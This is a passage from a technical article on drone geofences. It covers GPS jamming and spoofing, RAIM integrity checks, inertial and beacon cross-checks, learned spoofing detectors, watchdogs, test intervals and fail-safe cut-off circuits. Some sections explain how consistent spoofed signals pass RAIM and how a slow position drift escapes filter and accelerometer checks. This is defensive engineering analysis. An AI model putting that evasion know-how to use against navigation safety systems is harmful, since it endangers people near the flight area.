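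The alert refers operators to a 2023 CAA circular, which is summarised in sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026). The circular attributes a "dramatic increase" in jamming mainly to the growth of drones and efforts to counter their misuse, and warns that jamming can disable both geofencing and the return function. Large military trials have affected GPS receivers up to 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) away. The police and the armed forces also use weaker jammers to protect public events, and sometimes in unplanned emergencies, so equipment meant to stop a hostile drone can disable the fence on a lawful one nearby.

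The U.S. military and the FAA routinely run planned jamming and spoofing tests, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026). The department issued this bulletin after an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, killing four people, while the military was jamming GPS in the area. AIN (2026) reports that the aircraft's tracking data thinned to about one position a minute during the jamming, from one every two to three seconds when the jamming paused. The crew had reported the town near the airport in sight and were making a visual approach on a moonless night, so jamming's role in the crash is unclear. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* reports that investigators will not identify the cause until their final report in 2027.

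The best long-term figures come from airliners. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, shows that GPS losses per 1,000 flights doubled from 28.1 in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then almost levelled off at a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* reports that jamming incidents in IATA's database rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and spoofing incidents by 193%, though some of that increase may reflect greater awareness among crews. India's government counted 1,951 cases of interference in the two years to November 2025, GPS World reports, but it has collected the data only since 2023, when it made reporting compulsory.

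These rates do not apply directly to a survey drone. The horizon is about 360 kilometres away at an altitude of 10,000 metres, but only about 20 kilometres away at 30 metres. The curve of the Earth therefore shields a low drone from many of the jammers that affect airliners, although a weak source nearby can still disrupt it.

Many of these weak sources are accidental. GPS World's *GPS jamming at UAV expo* describes a European sampling project that had detected more than 450,000 potentially harmful signals by 2019. Experts judged only about 10% to be intentional, and the rest seemed to come from faulty equipment. At a drone trade show in San Diego in 2024, a company that sells direction finders traced strong interference with GPS frequencies to a film crew's wireless microphone. The crew could not repair or replace it, so the interference continued on and off until the show closed. Operators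 can look up planned jamming before a flight, but official notices don't cover accidental interference like this.

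## How can a vehicle tell that its own position is wrong?

A false position looks like any other set of coordinates, so a vehicle has to check its position against something else. It can use extra satellites, its own motion sensors, another receiver, a map of the ground or a nearby radio beacon. Each check detects some errors and misses others, and it has to detect an error before the vehicle uses up the fence's safety margin.

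### How large an error, and how much time?

At the stadium NASA first chose for its drone competition, the search area was 27 metres from the nearest boundary. The S1000 travelled about 15 metres as it fell, which leaves 12 metres for position error. If the receiver places the drone at the edge of the search area when it is really 12 metres closer to the boundary, and a check cuts the motors at that moment, the drone lands on the boundary. These 12 metres are the alert limit, the largest position error the operation can tolerate.

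The alert limit also determines how quickly a check has to work. An error growing at 0.2 m/s reaches 12 metres in 60 seconds, so the check must find it and the cut-off must act within that time. At 1 m/s, they have 12 seconds. These times are generous, because they don't allow for the fence's own delay or for strong wind. With the 21-metre fall that Geuther and colleagues calculated for a 15-knot wind, 6 metres remain, which an error growing at 0.2 m/s reaches in 30 seconds.

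Aviation sets similar limits. *Integrity* is how far a position can be trusted, and it includes a timely warning when the position should not be used. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter, gives a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres for one type of satellite-guided landing approach, with a warning required within 6 seconds. The chance of an error above that limit without a timely warning must be below 2 in 10 million per approach. A small drone in a small field can therefore need a tighter alert limit than a landing airliner.

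### Checking the satellites against each other

A receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its position. With a fifth, it can check whether all five distances agree, as Inside GNSS's *GPS EASY Suite II* explains. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

The receiver computes the position that best fits its measured distances to five satellites. It then calculates how far each satellite should be from that position and subtracts this from the measured distance to get the satellite's residual. If nothing is wrong, the residuals are about as large as the ordinary measurement noise. But if one satellite's clock is off by 100 nanoseconds, its measured distance is wrong by 30 metres. No position then fits all five distances closely, and the residuals grow.

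*Advanced RAIM* shows the test with just two measurements of a position on a line. One measurement gives 0 and the other gives 10, and each normally has a standard deviation of 1. The best fit is the average, 5. The test divides the difference between the measurements by $\sqrt 2$, so that noise alone would give a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The result here is about 7, which noise would practically never produce. At least one measurement must be wrong, but the test cannot tell which. A third measurement close to 0 would cast suspicion on the 10. A receiver likewise needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty one, according to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?*

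The receiver raises an alarm when the test result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3.3 in this example, noise alone causes a false alarm in about one check in 1,000, or about once every 200 seconds at five independent checks a second. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces this to about one false alarm every four days. But the higher threshold also lets a fault in one measurement shift the average by 3.5 units, rather than 2.3, before the test is more likely than not to catch it.

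A position that passes the test can still be wrong, so the receiver also computes a protection level, which is a bound on the position error at a stated risk. Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) describes the classic calculation, which assumes that the most damaging satellite has a fault just small enough to pass. Because of the geometry, a fault in some satellites moves the position a long way while barely changing the residuals.

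Suppose the threshold is 5 metres, and a fault in the worst satellite moves the position by 2 metres for every metre it adds to the residuals. A fault at the threshold causes a position error of 10 metres. The test would miss this fault half the time, because noise in the other distances is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. To miss no more than one fault in 1,000, the calculation has to assume a fault 3.1 standard deviations above the threshold. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, that fault adds 8.1 metres to the residuals and moves the position by 16.2 metres. Adding about 5 metres for ordinary noise in the position gives a protection level of about 21 metres.

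A position is reliable enough for the fence only while the protection level is below the alert limit. Here the protection level is 21 metres and the alert limit is 12, so the fence should not use the position, even though the actual error may be just 1 metre. The operator then has to enlarge the margin, wait for better satellite geometry or add another source of position. A receiver set up for ordinary aviation would not give a warning, because its alert limits are much larger. The limits that Garmin lists range from 2 nautical miles over oceans down to 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) for a simple approach, and even the smallest is almost three times the width of the survey field.

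### Why consistent false signals pass

Classic RAIM assumes that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. *Advanced RAIM* notes that this assumption may fail now that a receiver can use up to thirty satellites from several systems. A newer method leaves out each satellite or group of satellites that might be faulty, one at a time, and recomputes the position from the rest. It raises an alarm if any of these positions is too far from the one based on all the satellites. Designers have to list every combination of faults they want covered and give each a probability.

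A longer list does not help if all the false distances agree. If both measurements in the two-measurement example are 10 units too high, their difference is unchanged and the test passes. Someone who imitates every satellite can do the same in three dimensions. To place the receiver at a false position $x'$ with a clock error $b'$, the false signals only have to produce the distances

$$r_i = \lVert x' - s_i \rVert + c\,b'$$

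for every satellite position $s_i$. The best fit is then exactly $x'$, and all the residuals are zero apart from noise. The protection level stays small too, because the geometry looks good and the calculation allows for only a few faults.

Consistent errors can also arise without an attacker. *Advanced RAIM* mentions two cases in which several satellites in GLONASS, the Russian satellite system, were affected at once. Comparing GLONASS with GPS protects against such faults, and aviation treats simultaneous faults in two systems as too unlikely to matter. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, because different organisations run the systems, but not for attacks, because an attacker can imitate both.

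A receiver may give little warning that its signals are false. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) describes recorded attacks on a stationary receiver that supplies accurate time. The false signals shifted the receiver's clock but barely changed its position, so the distances remained consistent. The receiver's integrity flag stayed normal, and in one attack it reported throughout that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds or better. These attacks targeted the clock rather than the position, but they got past the check in the same way.

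RAIM can still detect an attack that imitates only some of the satellites, because the false distances will probably conflict with the real ones. It also detects single faulty satellites, and sometimes reflections, if enough of the signals are good.

### Checking GPS against motion sensors

False signals can change the position a receiver reports, but they do not affect an accelerometer. If the reported position jumps 20 metres sideways and the accelerometer measures no sideways acceleration, the position is probably wrong.

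Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, built a monitor with such a check for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center that can carry 85 kg. It reads data from the helicopter's flight recorder, so the control software does not have to send it anything. Among its rules are alarms for these conditions:

- Fewer than 10 GPS positions arrive within 3 seconds.
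- The receiver reports fewer than 9 satellites more than 12 times within 5 seconds.
- The horizontal speed differs from its ten-second average by more than 0.4 m/s.
- The position calculated from the accelerometer differs from the GPS position by more than 0.5 metres.

The first three rules use only GPS data, so they can reveal poor reception but not a well-made fake signal that changes the reported position smoothly. The last rule checks GPS against other data.

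The team put the rules on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. The chip shares no processor time or memory with the autopilot, and engineers can calculate before the flight how much of it the monitor will use. The cross-check used 23,261 look-up tables (the chip's small logic units), the GPS rules used 34,630, and a fence with twelve edges used 26,181. None of the three used more than 600 bytes of memory or about 2.1 watts at peak.

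These requirements are modest for a large helicopter, but the team compiled the three parts separately. Together they would need about 84,000 logic units, and the chip has only about 50,000, judging by the percentages reported for the two GPS checks. Unless the parts can share circuits, a fence with both checks needs a larger chip.

To test the effect of poor reception, the team pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard. Its speed should have changed smoothly, but the GPS speed was wrong by up to 1.5 m/s, mainly because the walls reflected the signals. An error this large also affects the fence's predictions. Braking at 3 m/s², a drone needs about 4 metres to stop from 5 m/s but about 7 metres from 6.5 m/s.

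In a replay of the yard data, the GPS rules produced 113 alarms and the cross-check produced another 36. Many of the 113 had the same cause, since speed errors tended to occur when few satellites were available. The monitor also found all twelve fence crossings in the log of an earlier helicopter mission. The replay used real sensor data with realistic timing, but the paper reports no flight with the monitor on board. The alarm counts show that the monitor reacts to bad reception, but the paper gives no independent record of the aircraft's path through the yard, so readers can't tell how many errors the monitor missed.

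### What an accelerometer cannot see

The 0.5-metre threshold is hard to use with ordinary sensors. If the accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high, the calculated position is wrong by $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 10^2 = 0.5$ metres after 10 seconds, which would trigger the alarm on a healthy flight. The rule as printed runs the calculation from the start of the flight and never resets it, so the error reaches 18 metres after a minute.

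Ordinary GPS noise is also a problem. If the position error has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, about three in four readings are off by more than 0.5 metres. GPS errors change slowly, so they partly cancel out in a comparison over a few seconds, but half a metre is still a very tight tolerance.

The paper's appendix has a different version of the cross-check, which compares velocities averaged over 10 seconds and warns if they differ by more than 0.5, presumably in metres per second. An accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² adds only 0.1 m/s in that time, so this version should cause fewer false alarms. But a position error that grows at 0.2 m/s produces a velocity difference of only 0.2 m/s, which never reaches the threshold, so the drone would use up its 12 metres without an alarm.

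An accelerometer measures changes in velocity, so if a false position slides sideways at a constant 0.2 m/s, the sensor could detect only the start of the slide. An attacker can hide even that by building up to 0.2 m/s over a minute, an acceleration of about 0.003 m/s², which is a third of the sensor error in the example. To detect the drift within that minute, the drone would need an accelerometer error below about 0.003 m/s² and a tilt estimate accurate to about 0.02 degrees, and small drones rarely have sensors that good.

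Ground vehicles have an advantage in detecting position errors because their wheel sensors measure speed directly. If a parked car's GPS position drifts at 0.2 m/s while its wheels are not turning, the position is wrong. An underwater vehicle can make the same check by using sound to measure its speed, and a drone can do something similar with a downward-facing camera.

### How a filter absorbs a slow drift

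Most autopilots combine GPS and inertial positions into a single estimate with a filter, usually a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the inertial sensors, compares the prediction with the next GPS reading, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The inertial sensors smooth out GPS noise, and GPS keeps the inertial errors from accumulating.

A monitor can raise an alarm when the difference between prediction and reading gets too large. This works for a sudden jump, but a slow drift pulls the filter along with it. Suppose a simple filter corrects its position by a tenth of the difference, five times a second. A drift of 0.2 m/s moves the GPS position by 0.04 metres between readings. The difference $d$ grows until each correction makes up for the latest movement:

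$$0.1\,d = 0.04 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.4\ \text{m}$$

The difference never exceeds 0.4 metres, so an alarm set at 0.5 metres does not go off. After 60 seconds the filter's position is almost 12 metres wrong. Real filters also estimate velocity and sensor errors from GPS, and they can wrongly count the drift as one of these, which shrinks the difference towards zero. A drift of 1 m/s would produce a difference of 2 metres in the simple filter and set off the alarm within a few seconds.

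To avoid this, a monitor can keep a second inertial estimate that GPS does not correct. But with the 0.01 m/s² sensor error, that estimate is off by 18 metres after a minute, which is more than the alert limit. The monitor can also look for small differences that keep pointing the same way, since noise mostly cancels out over time, whereas a drift adds up. Chen, Zhou and Xue (2026), in *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection*, added such a trend test to a learned detector for quadcopters and cut the delay in detecting drifts from 119 time steps to 39. At one step a second, 119 steps would exceed the 60-second limit and 39 would meet it.

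*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a less direct way to detect spoofing. It uses a drone controller trained by reinforcement learning, which constantly estimates how well its current actions will turn out. The detector looks for sudden changes in the pattern of these estimates. Because this check depends on the learned controller, it is a poor basis for a fence that has to stay independent of that controller.

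### Other things to compare with

To detect a slow drift in its position, a vehicle needs to check it against a source that does not drift and that the attacker does not control. Some sources come much closer to this than others.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second GNSS receiver | A broken receiver or cable | False signals that reach both receivers, and reflections that affect both |
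| Signal strength and frequency | Crude attacks, such as signals that are much too strong | Careful imitations |
| Authenticated signals | Invented satellite messages | Genuine signals that an attacker records and rebroadcasts |
| Camera and stored images | Jumps and slow drifts, whatever their cause | Errors at night, in fog, or over water, snow and uniform crops |
| Height sensor and terrain map | Large errors over hilly ground or a varied seabed | Almost any error over flat ground |
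| Local radio beacons | Jumps and slow drifts in the GPS position | Errors where a building blocks the beacons, or wrong beacon coordinates |

Two receivers can reveal some attacks if their antennas are far enough apart. A single transmitter sends both receivers the same false signals, so they compute the same position despite the distance between their antennas. On a small drone the antennas may be only half a metre apart, a difference that ordinary position noise would hide. A receiver can measure more precisely by tracking the phase of the radio wave. The main civilian GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, so its phase reveals movements of a centimetre or less.

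Drones in a swarm are further apart and can compare measurements. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) considers an attacker who shifts the whole swarm while keeping the apparent distances between the drones correct. The method works because a nearby transmitter lies in a different direction from each drone, whereas a satellite lies in nearly the same direction from all of them. The drones exchange two values per satellite and measure the distances between them by short-range radio.

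In 20,000 simulated trials with genuine signals, the method raised a false alarm in 0.06 to 0.13% of cases. At one test a second, that would be a false alarm every 13 to 28 minutes, which is acceptable for a warning but too frequent for a motor cut-off. So far, all the evidence comes from simulation. The method also can't help a lone survey drone, which has no partners to compare with.

Signal-level checks use features the receiver already measures, such as each signal's strength and the frequency shift caused by the satellite's motion. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) rates these checks as cheap and simple but ineffective against stealthy attacks. Few authenticated signals are available to civilians, and even these can be spoofed, because a recorded signal keeps its valid signature when someone rebroadcasts it with a delay. The survey therefore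 goes too far in saying that authenticated signals protect against all types of spoofing.

More specialised equipment may do better, such as the portable detector that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States developed for use in moving lorries. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks* (2026), it can tell false signals from real ones even when both are equally strong or the attacker replaces only some of the real signals. The article gives no rates of missed attacks or false alarms, so it is hard to judge how far a fence could rely on the detector.

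*Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) combines a signal check with motion sensors. Every small jolt of the vehicle moves the antenna, which changes the phase of genuine signals in a way that the accelerometer can confirm. A distant attacker does not know about the jolts and cannot easily reproduce their effect. The comparison covers a very short time, so sensor errors do not build up, and cheap phone-grade sensors performed as well as industrial ones. The detector was right up to 90% of the time in laboratory and field tests, including at Jammertest 2024, a Norwegian event where organisers broadcast interference for testing. This is a promising way to avoid the drift problem, but a detector that is wrong at least one time in ten cannot control a cut-off without further confirmation.

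### A position that does not depend on satellites

Young and colleagues argue that a fence can monitor an autopilot effectively only if its positioning is better than the autopilot's, so Safeguard uses Locata's ground transmitters as a second source of position data. The researchers considered the radio beacons that crewed aircraft use, but a drone near the ground often has no clear line of sight to them. Transmitters around the site avoid this problem.

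Suppose GPS and the beacons each have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres along the road. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 metres. Suppose also that the alarm threshold is four times that, or 8.5 metres, and the monitor takes five independent readings a second. Noise would then cause a false alarm about once every 53 minutes. Requiring three readings in a row above the threshold makes such alarms extremely rare. A drift of 0.2 m/s reaches the threshold after about 42 seconds, about 18 seconds before the error reaches the alert limit. Unlike the inertial check, this check works just as well if the drift starts gently.

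Comparing two positions does not show which one is wrong, but this doesn't matter if the fence ends the flight whenever they disagree. An operator who wants to continue the flight needs a third source. The main drawback of radio beacons is that someone has to set them up, measure their positions and keep them powered. This is feasible for a farm or test range that drones use every week, but not for a delivery route across a city. An attacker can also jam or imitate the beacons' radio signals, although this requires different equipment and knowledge of the site.

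Using existing transmitters may be cheaper. ASSURE, a research alliance of universities, tested navigation by mobile-phone signals for drones. *Position-based Rogue Access Point Detection* (2024) describes versions of RAIM that add distances to mobile masts or measurements of Wi-Fi signals to the distances from satellites. This makes it harder to fake a consistent set of distances, because the attacker would have to imitate the local masts too. However, positions from masts and Wi-Fi may be tens of metres less accurate than those from GPS, and a source with an error of 30 metres cannot confirm that GPS is right to within 12 metres.

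A drone can check its position with a camera, which needs no transmitters. If it compares the ground below with stored aerial photographs, its error does not grow with time, but if it only measures movement from one image to the next, small errors add up over the distance flown. Both methods work poorly over a wheat field because one patch looks much like the next. The road along the edge would be easy to recognise, so the drone would have a good reference there, where it needs one most.

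### Learned detectors and their false alarms

Many recent detectors are neural networks trained on examples of normal and spoofed data. They can detect combinations of small signs that no engineer would write down as a rule. Published scores are high, but anyone using a detector for a geofence needs to know how often it misses attacks, how often it raises false alarms and whether it works on attacks that were not in its training examples.

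Researchers at East Texas A&M University compared eight models for detecting GPS spoofing from short stretches of a drone's motion data, without any GPS readings. According to the university's account, *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), they used a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 42 of them normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others gave it coordinates that changed over time. The best models had already been trained on large collections of other data. One of these, Chronos, used just 10 consecutive readings and scored 97.5% on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct.

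The researchers kept 22 whole flights for the test. This is much better than mixing short stretches from all the flights, because neighbouring stretches are nearly identical and a model could match a test stretch to a flight in its training data. But 22 flights is a small sample. Harrison gives no separate false-alarm rate and mentions no test on attack types missing from the training data. The detector also finds spoofing only through its effect on the drone's motion, and a drone that follows a slow drift at 0.2 m/s may move much as it would on a normal flight.

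*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers gradual spoofing attacks on road vehicles and reports both false alarms and missed attacks. The table compares its detector with a temporal convolutional network, which had the highest overall score of four standard models. The last column assumes one independent decision per second.

| Data | Detector | Missed attacks | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
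|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | New | 4.3% | 0.9% | 116 s |
| Dataset 1 | Standard | 4.4% | 1.1% | 95 s |
| Dataset 3 | New | 2.7% | 3.2% | 32 s |
| Dataset 3 | Standard | 1.7% | 6.8% | 15 s |

The new detector has the better overall score on both datasets, although the standard one misses fewer attacks on Dataset 3. Neither is reliable enough to control a cut-off by itself. On a 20-minute flight with 1,200 decisions, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% means about 10 false alarms. To limit false cut-offs to one flight in 1,000, the rate would have to be below about one in 1.2 million decisions. A monitor could wait for several alarms in a row within the 60-second limit. But whatever causes an error in one second is often still present in the next, so waiting helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

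A learned detector is better suited to triggering a less drastic response, such as alerting the pilot or ending the survey early while the drone is still far from the boundary. A false alarm then wastes some time but doesn't destroy the drone.

The choice of examples can also make a detector look better than it is. Uncrewed Systems' *Securing GNSS with AI* describes one that predicts the next five positions from the last 5 seconds of flight. Its developers tested it on 30,000 flight segments, half of them with false offsets of 10 to 100 metres. Offsets of that size are a problem for a fence with a 12-metre alert limit, but a 50-metre offset is much easier to detect than a drift of 0.2 m/s. In a widely available drone dataset, *A DATASET for GPS Spoofing Detection on Unmanned Aerial System* (Aissou, 2022), the genuine signals come from a receiver on top of a road vehicle and on several buildings,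 and the attacks are simulated. A detector trained on these data may have had no examples of signals received on a tilting, vibrating drone.

Ordinary faults deserve as much attention as attacks. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) provides 1,396 logs from over 52 hours of real flights, in which the position and altitude anomalies occurred naturally. Developers can use the normal flights to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but even a detector that raised no false alarms in 52 hours could have a true rate of one every 17 hours.

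### Do they work on unfamiliar attacks?

Xu, Sun and colleagues write in *A Cross-Scenario GNSS Spoofing Detection Method Based on Transfer Learning* that existing spoofing detection methods generalise poorly from one scenario to another. EIN Presswire's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release about a paper from China's National University of Defense Technology, says accuracy can fall to around 50% in unseen scenarios. If half the samples are spoofed, that is no better than random guessing.

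The team's own detector uses the physical relationship between two measurements of a receiver's changing distance from a satellite, one from the timing code in the signal and the other from the phase of the radio wave that carries it. The two measurements agree closely when the signal is genuine, but often don't when it is false. Training penalizes the detector's network for predictions that conflict with this relationship, so it depends less on quirks of the training data.

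The team tested the network on ten scenarios that were absent from training, with stationary and moving receivers and false signals of different strengths. It averaged over 98% accuracy on familiar scenarios and kept more than 92.7% of that accuracy on the unfamiliar ones, which means about 91% accuracy at worst, or one wrong decision in eleven. Testing on whole unseen scenarios gives much stronger evidence than a high score on familiar ones. However, the scenarios came from existing benchmark collections, and an attacker who knows how the detector works can try to keep the code and the wave consistent.

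## How can a fence reveal that it has stopped working?

The monitor runs the position checks, so they stop when it stops. If it freezes ten minutes into a flight, the survey drone keeps flying its strips, and the operator sees no sign that the fence has failed until the drone heads for the road.

Engineers call a fault like this a latent failure because it stays hidden until someone needs the protective function. An autopilot failure usually shows within seconds, when the drone swerves or drops. Fence failures are less obvious, so either designers have to make them visible or operators have to test the fence often enough that a failure can't stay hidden for long.

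### What a test interval buys

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the fence doesn't work when the drone would otherwise leave the field. It depends on how long ago somebody last checked the fence.

Suppose the fence fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour and the operator tests it every $T$ hours. After a passed test, the chance that the fence has failed within $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ while this is small. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to $\lambda T$ just before the next. A demand can come at any time in between, so the relevant figure is the average:

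$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.001 per hour and a test every 10 hours, the fence's average probability of failing on demand is 0.005, or one demand in 200. If the crew tests the same fence before each half-hour flight, the average is 0.00025, or one demand in 4,000. To meet EASA's figure of 1 in 100 for the termination system, the crew would need to test this fence at least every 20 hours.

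Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of slides on protective systems for industrial plants, point out that this average is also the share of time the system is not working. By their method, when a test exposes a failure in a single fence, the fence has been out of service for half the test interval on average. With a 10-hour interval, that is about ten half-hour flights without a working fence, so a failed test deserves the same attention as a near miss.

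Failed tests are rare, so it is tempting to skip the tests. At 0.001 failures per hour, a crew that makes four half-hour flights a day would see a failed pre-flight test about once every 500 days. An operator with 25 such drones would see one about every 20 days, so it helps to pool records across a fleet.

The rate of 0.001 is only an illustration, and measuring the real rate takes a long time. Geuther and colleagues flew Safeguard 48 times to prepare for their competition, for a total of only 4 hours. Even if no hidden failure occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as 0.75 per hour. Confirming a rate of 0.001 would take about 3,000 hours without a failure.

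The formula counts only flying hours, but a connector can also come loose in the back of a van, so the best time for a test is just before take-off. The formula also assumes that nobody flies the drone while the fence is awaiting repair, and that demands, the occasions when the fence has to stop the drone, are much rarer than tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that the demand rate times the test interval should be far below 1. If the autopilot heads for the boundary once in 1,000 half-hour flights, a 10-hour interval gives 0.02, which meets the rule. A 500-hour interval gives 1, and the operator could easily find out that the fence has failed only when the drone escapes.

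### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A watchdog timer can reveal a monitor that freezes in the air, which a pre-flight test can't do. The monitor sends a short pulse, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and each pulse restarts a countdown in a separate circuit. If the monitor freezes, the pulses stop, the countdown runs out and the circuit acts.

The drone keeps moving while the circuit waits for missing pulses. If a pulse is due every 0.1 seconds and the circuit waits for three missing pulses, a drone at 10 m/s flies 3 metres before the circuit reacts, so the fence's margin has to include that distance. Baumeister and colleagues wrote a similar timing rule for the computers that receive remote-control commands on Volocopter's aircraft. If such a computer loses its connection to the main controller and fails to switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds, the monitor reports a violation.

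The ArduPilot autopilot has a watchdog that restarts the processor when code hangs. According to ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump*, this "may or may not save the vehicle" in flight, and users can switch the watchdog off. A restart is a reasonable way to try to save an aircraft, but if the fence runs on the same processor, the drone has no fence until the restart is complete. If that takes 5 seconds, a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 50 metres, more than the survey drone's entire 43-metre margin. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* also warns that the standard emergency functions do not detect autopilot hardware failures, restarts in the air or malfunctioning software.

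A monitor can also keep sending heartbeats after its boundary check has crashed if a timer in the processor generates them. It is safer for the boundary check itself to send the heartbeat at the end of each complete cycle.

In a stricter version, the watchdog sends the check an invented position between real position readings, sometimes inside the field and sometimes over the road, and confirms that the result is correct. A program stuck on "compliant" fails this test within about a second. The cut-off must ignore the results for invented positions, or the test would drop a healthy drone. This requires extra software, which somebody has to verify.

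Self-tests like these reveal many failures sooner. If they catch 90% of failures almost at once, and the fence responds safely, only the remaining 10% count towards $\lambda T/2$. With a full test every 10 hours, the probability of failure on demand then falls from 0.005 to 0.0005. The remaining failures tend to be in parts that a processor can't test by itself, such as the device that cuts the power.

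### Testing the cut-off without losing the drone

Safeguard only produces a signal, so the NASA team built a small interface box to turn that signal into a severed motor cable. The team wanted the box to weigh less than 8 ounces (227 grams), to be easy to inspect, and to have a test mode that did not endanger the drone. It has two switches and two lights:

- The ready light shows that Safeguard is operating and that the crew can arm the box. It goes out when Safeguard orders a termination.
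- The arming switch connects or disconnects the relay that fires the explosive cutter.
- The bypass switch sends the firing current either through the cutter or through the test light.
- The test light comes on in bypass mode when the cutter would have fired.

In bypass mode, a crew can test the fence by flying towards the boundary without losing the drone. The test light comes on only if Safeguard, its relay and the wiring up to the bypass switch all work. An on-board camera can film the ready light, so the team can check where the drone was when the signal came. Both drones that the team later brought down had first completed two practice runs in this mode, and the signals came at the expected places.

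Early flights also exposed a fault in the data recording. Some data went missing if the crew unplugged the network cable before disconnecting the Safeguard program in the software. The fault didn't affect containment, but it shows how a problem can go unnoticed during a flight.

Bypass mode does not test the cutter. Each cutter works only once, so nobody can test the one that will fly. The team reported good results from laboratory tests on similar cables. In flight, cutters severed two dummy wires and two motor cables, but four successes in four attempts are compatible with a failure rate of about 50%. To show with 95% confidence that at most one cutter in 100 fails, the team would have to fire about 300 from the same batch without a failure.

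HSE uses invented figures to work through the same problem for a shut-off valve in an industrial plant. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year. If the plant tests it fully every four years, its average probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals some of the failures and lowers that probability to 0.015. But even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because they never reveal the other failures.

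The effect on a fence can be much larger. Suppose the pre-flight test covers 90% of the failures, and the other 10% stay hidden until the operator fully tests or replaces the cut-off after 200 flying hours:

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{2} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.001 \times 200}{2} \approx 0.010$$

A crew that assumed its pre-flight test covered everything would calculate 0.00025, which is 40 times too low. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure "overly optimistic" for many applications, because realistic tests are often infeasible or even dangerous.

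The switches also add a way for the fence to fail. If the crew leaves the box in bypass mode, a light comes on when the drone crosses the terminate boundary, but the drone flies on towards the road. The ready light depends on Safeguard's state, so the crew still has to check both switches before take-off.

### Circuits that treat silence as danger

A designer can also build the cut-off so that the motors run only while a signal keeps arriving. A broken wire, a flat battery or a crashed monitor then ends the signal and the flight, which reveals the failure. The kill switch at Goodwood needed a signal to stop the motors, so they kept running without one.

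*System and apparatus for assured Limitation of flight operations*, a British patent application, describes a fence built on this principle. Separate modules check the communication link, the position and the altitude, and each must output "SAFE". The position module outputs "SAFE" only while the estimated time to the boundary exceeds a minimum. If any module's output is not "SAFE", a final module terminates the flight, for example by opening a relay between the motors and their power source.

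One module handles stop orders from the ground and outputs "SAFE" until one arrives. On its own, this module would be dangerous, because it would keep outputting "SAFE" if the radio died and no orders could get through. The separate check on the communication link covers that case. The patent application is evidence of a sensible design, but it doesn't show how well the design works in flight.

An output can also get stuck on "SAFE". Engineers can guard against this by requiring the output to alternate between two values many times a second. If it sticks on either value, a circuit cuts the power.

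Safeguard's relay is closed in normal flight and opens to order a termination. It opens in any of these cases:

- Either of the two GPS sources fails.
- The two sources diverge too much.
- The drone exceeds the altitude limits.
- The drone is too close to the boundary for its speed and height.

The two GPS rules terminate the flight when the fence's own position data is faulty, so the drone can't continue on a single unchecked source.

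Geuther and colleagues describe the relay as closed "by default", but they don't say whether electric power or a spring holds its contacts together. If power does, the contacts open when Safeguard loses power, and the flight ends. If a spring does, they stay closed, and the drone flies on without a fence. Safeguard's outputs start in the "violation" state, which suggests that power holds the contacts. A crew can check by disconnecting Safeguard's power on the ground, with the interface box in bypass mode.

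The last step of the chain does not fail safely in either case. The interface box has to send 1 amp through the cutter to fire it, so a flat battery or a broken wire there prevents the termination. A designer could reduce the risk by continuously passing a current far too weak to fire the cutter through it. If that current stopped, the crew would know the firing circuit was broken. The check would not reveal a jammed blade or a faulty explosive charge.

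### What keeps the relay closed when it should open

Safeguard's relay stays closed if false signals or a blocked view of the sky make both GPS sources wrong in the same way, because neither has failed and they still agree.

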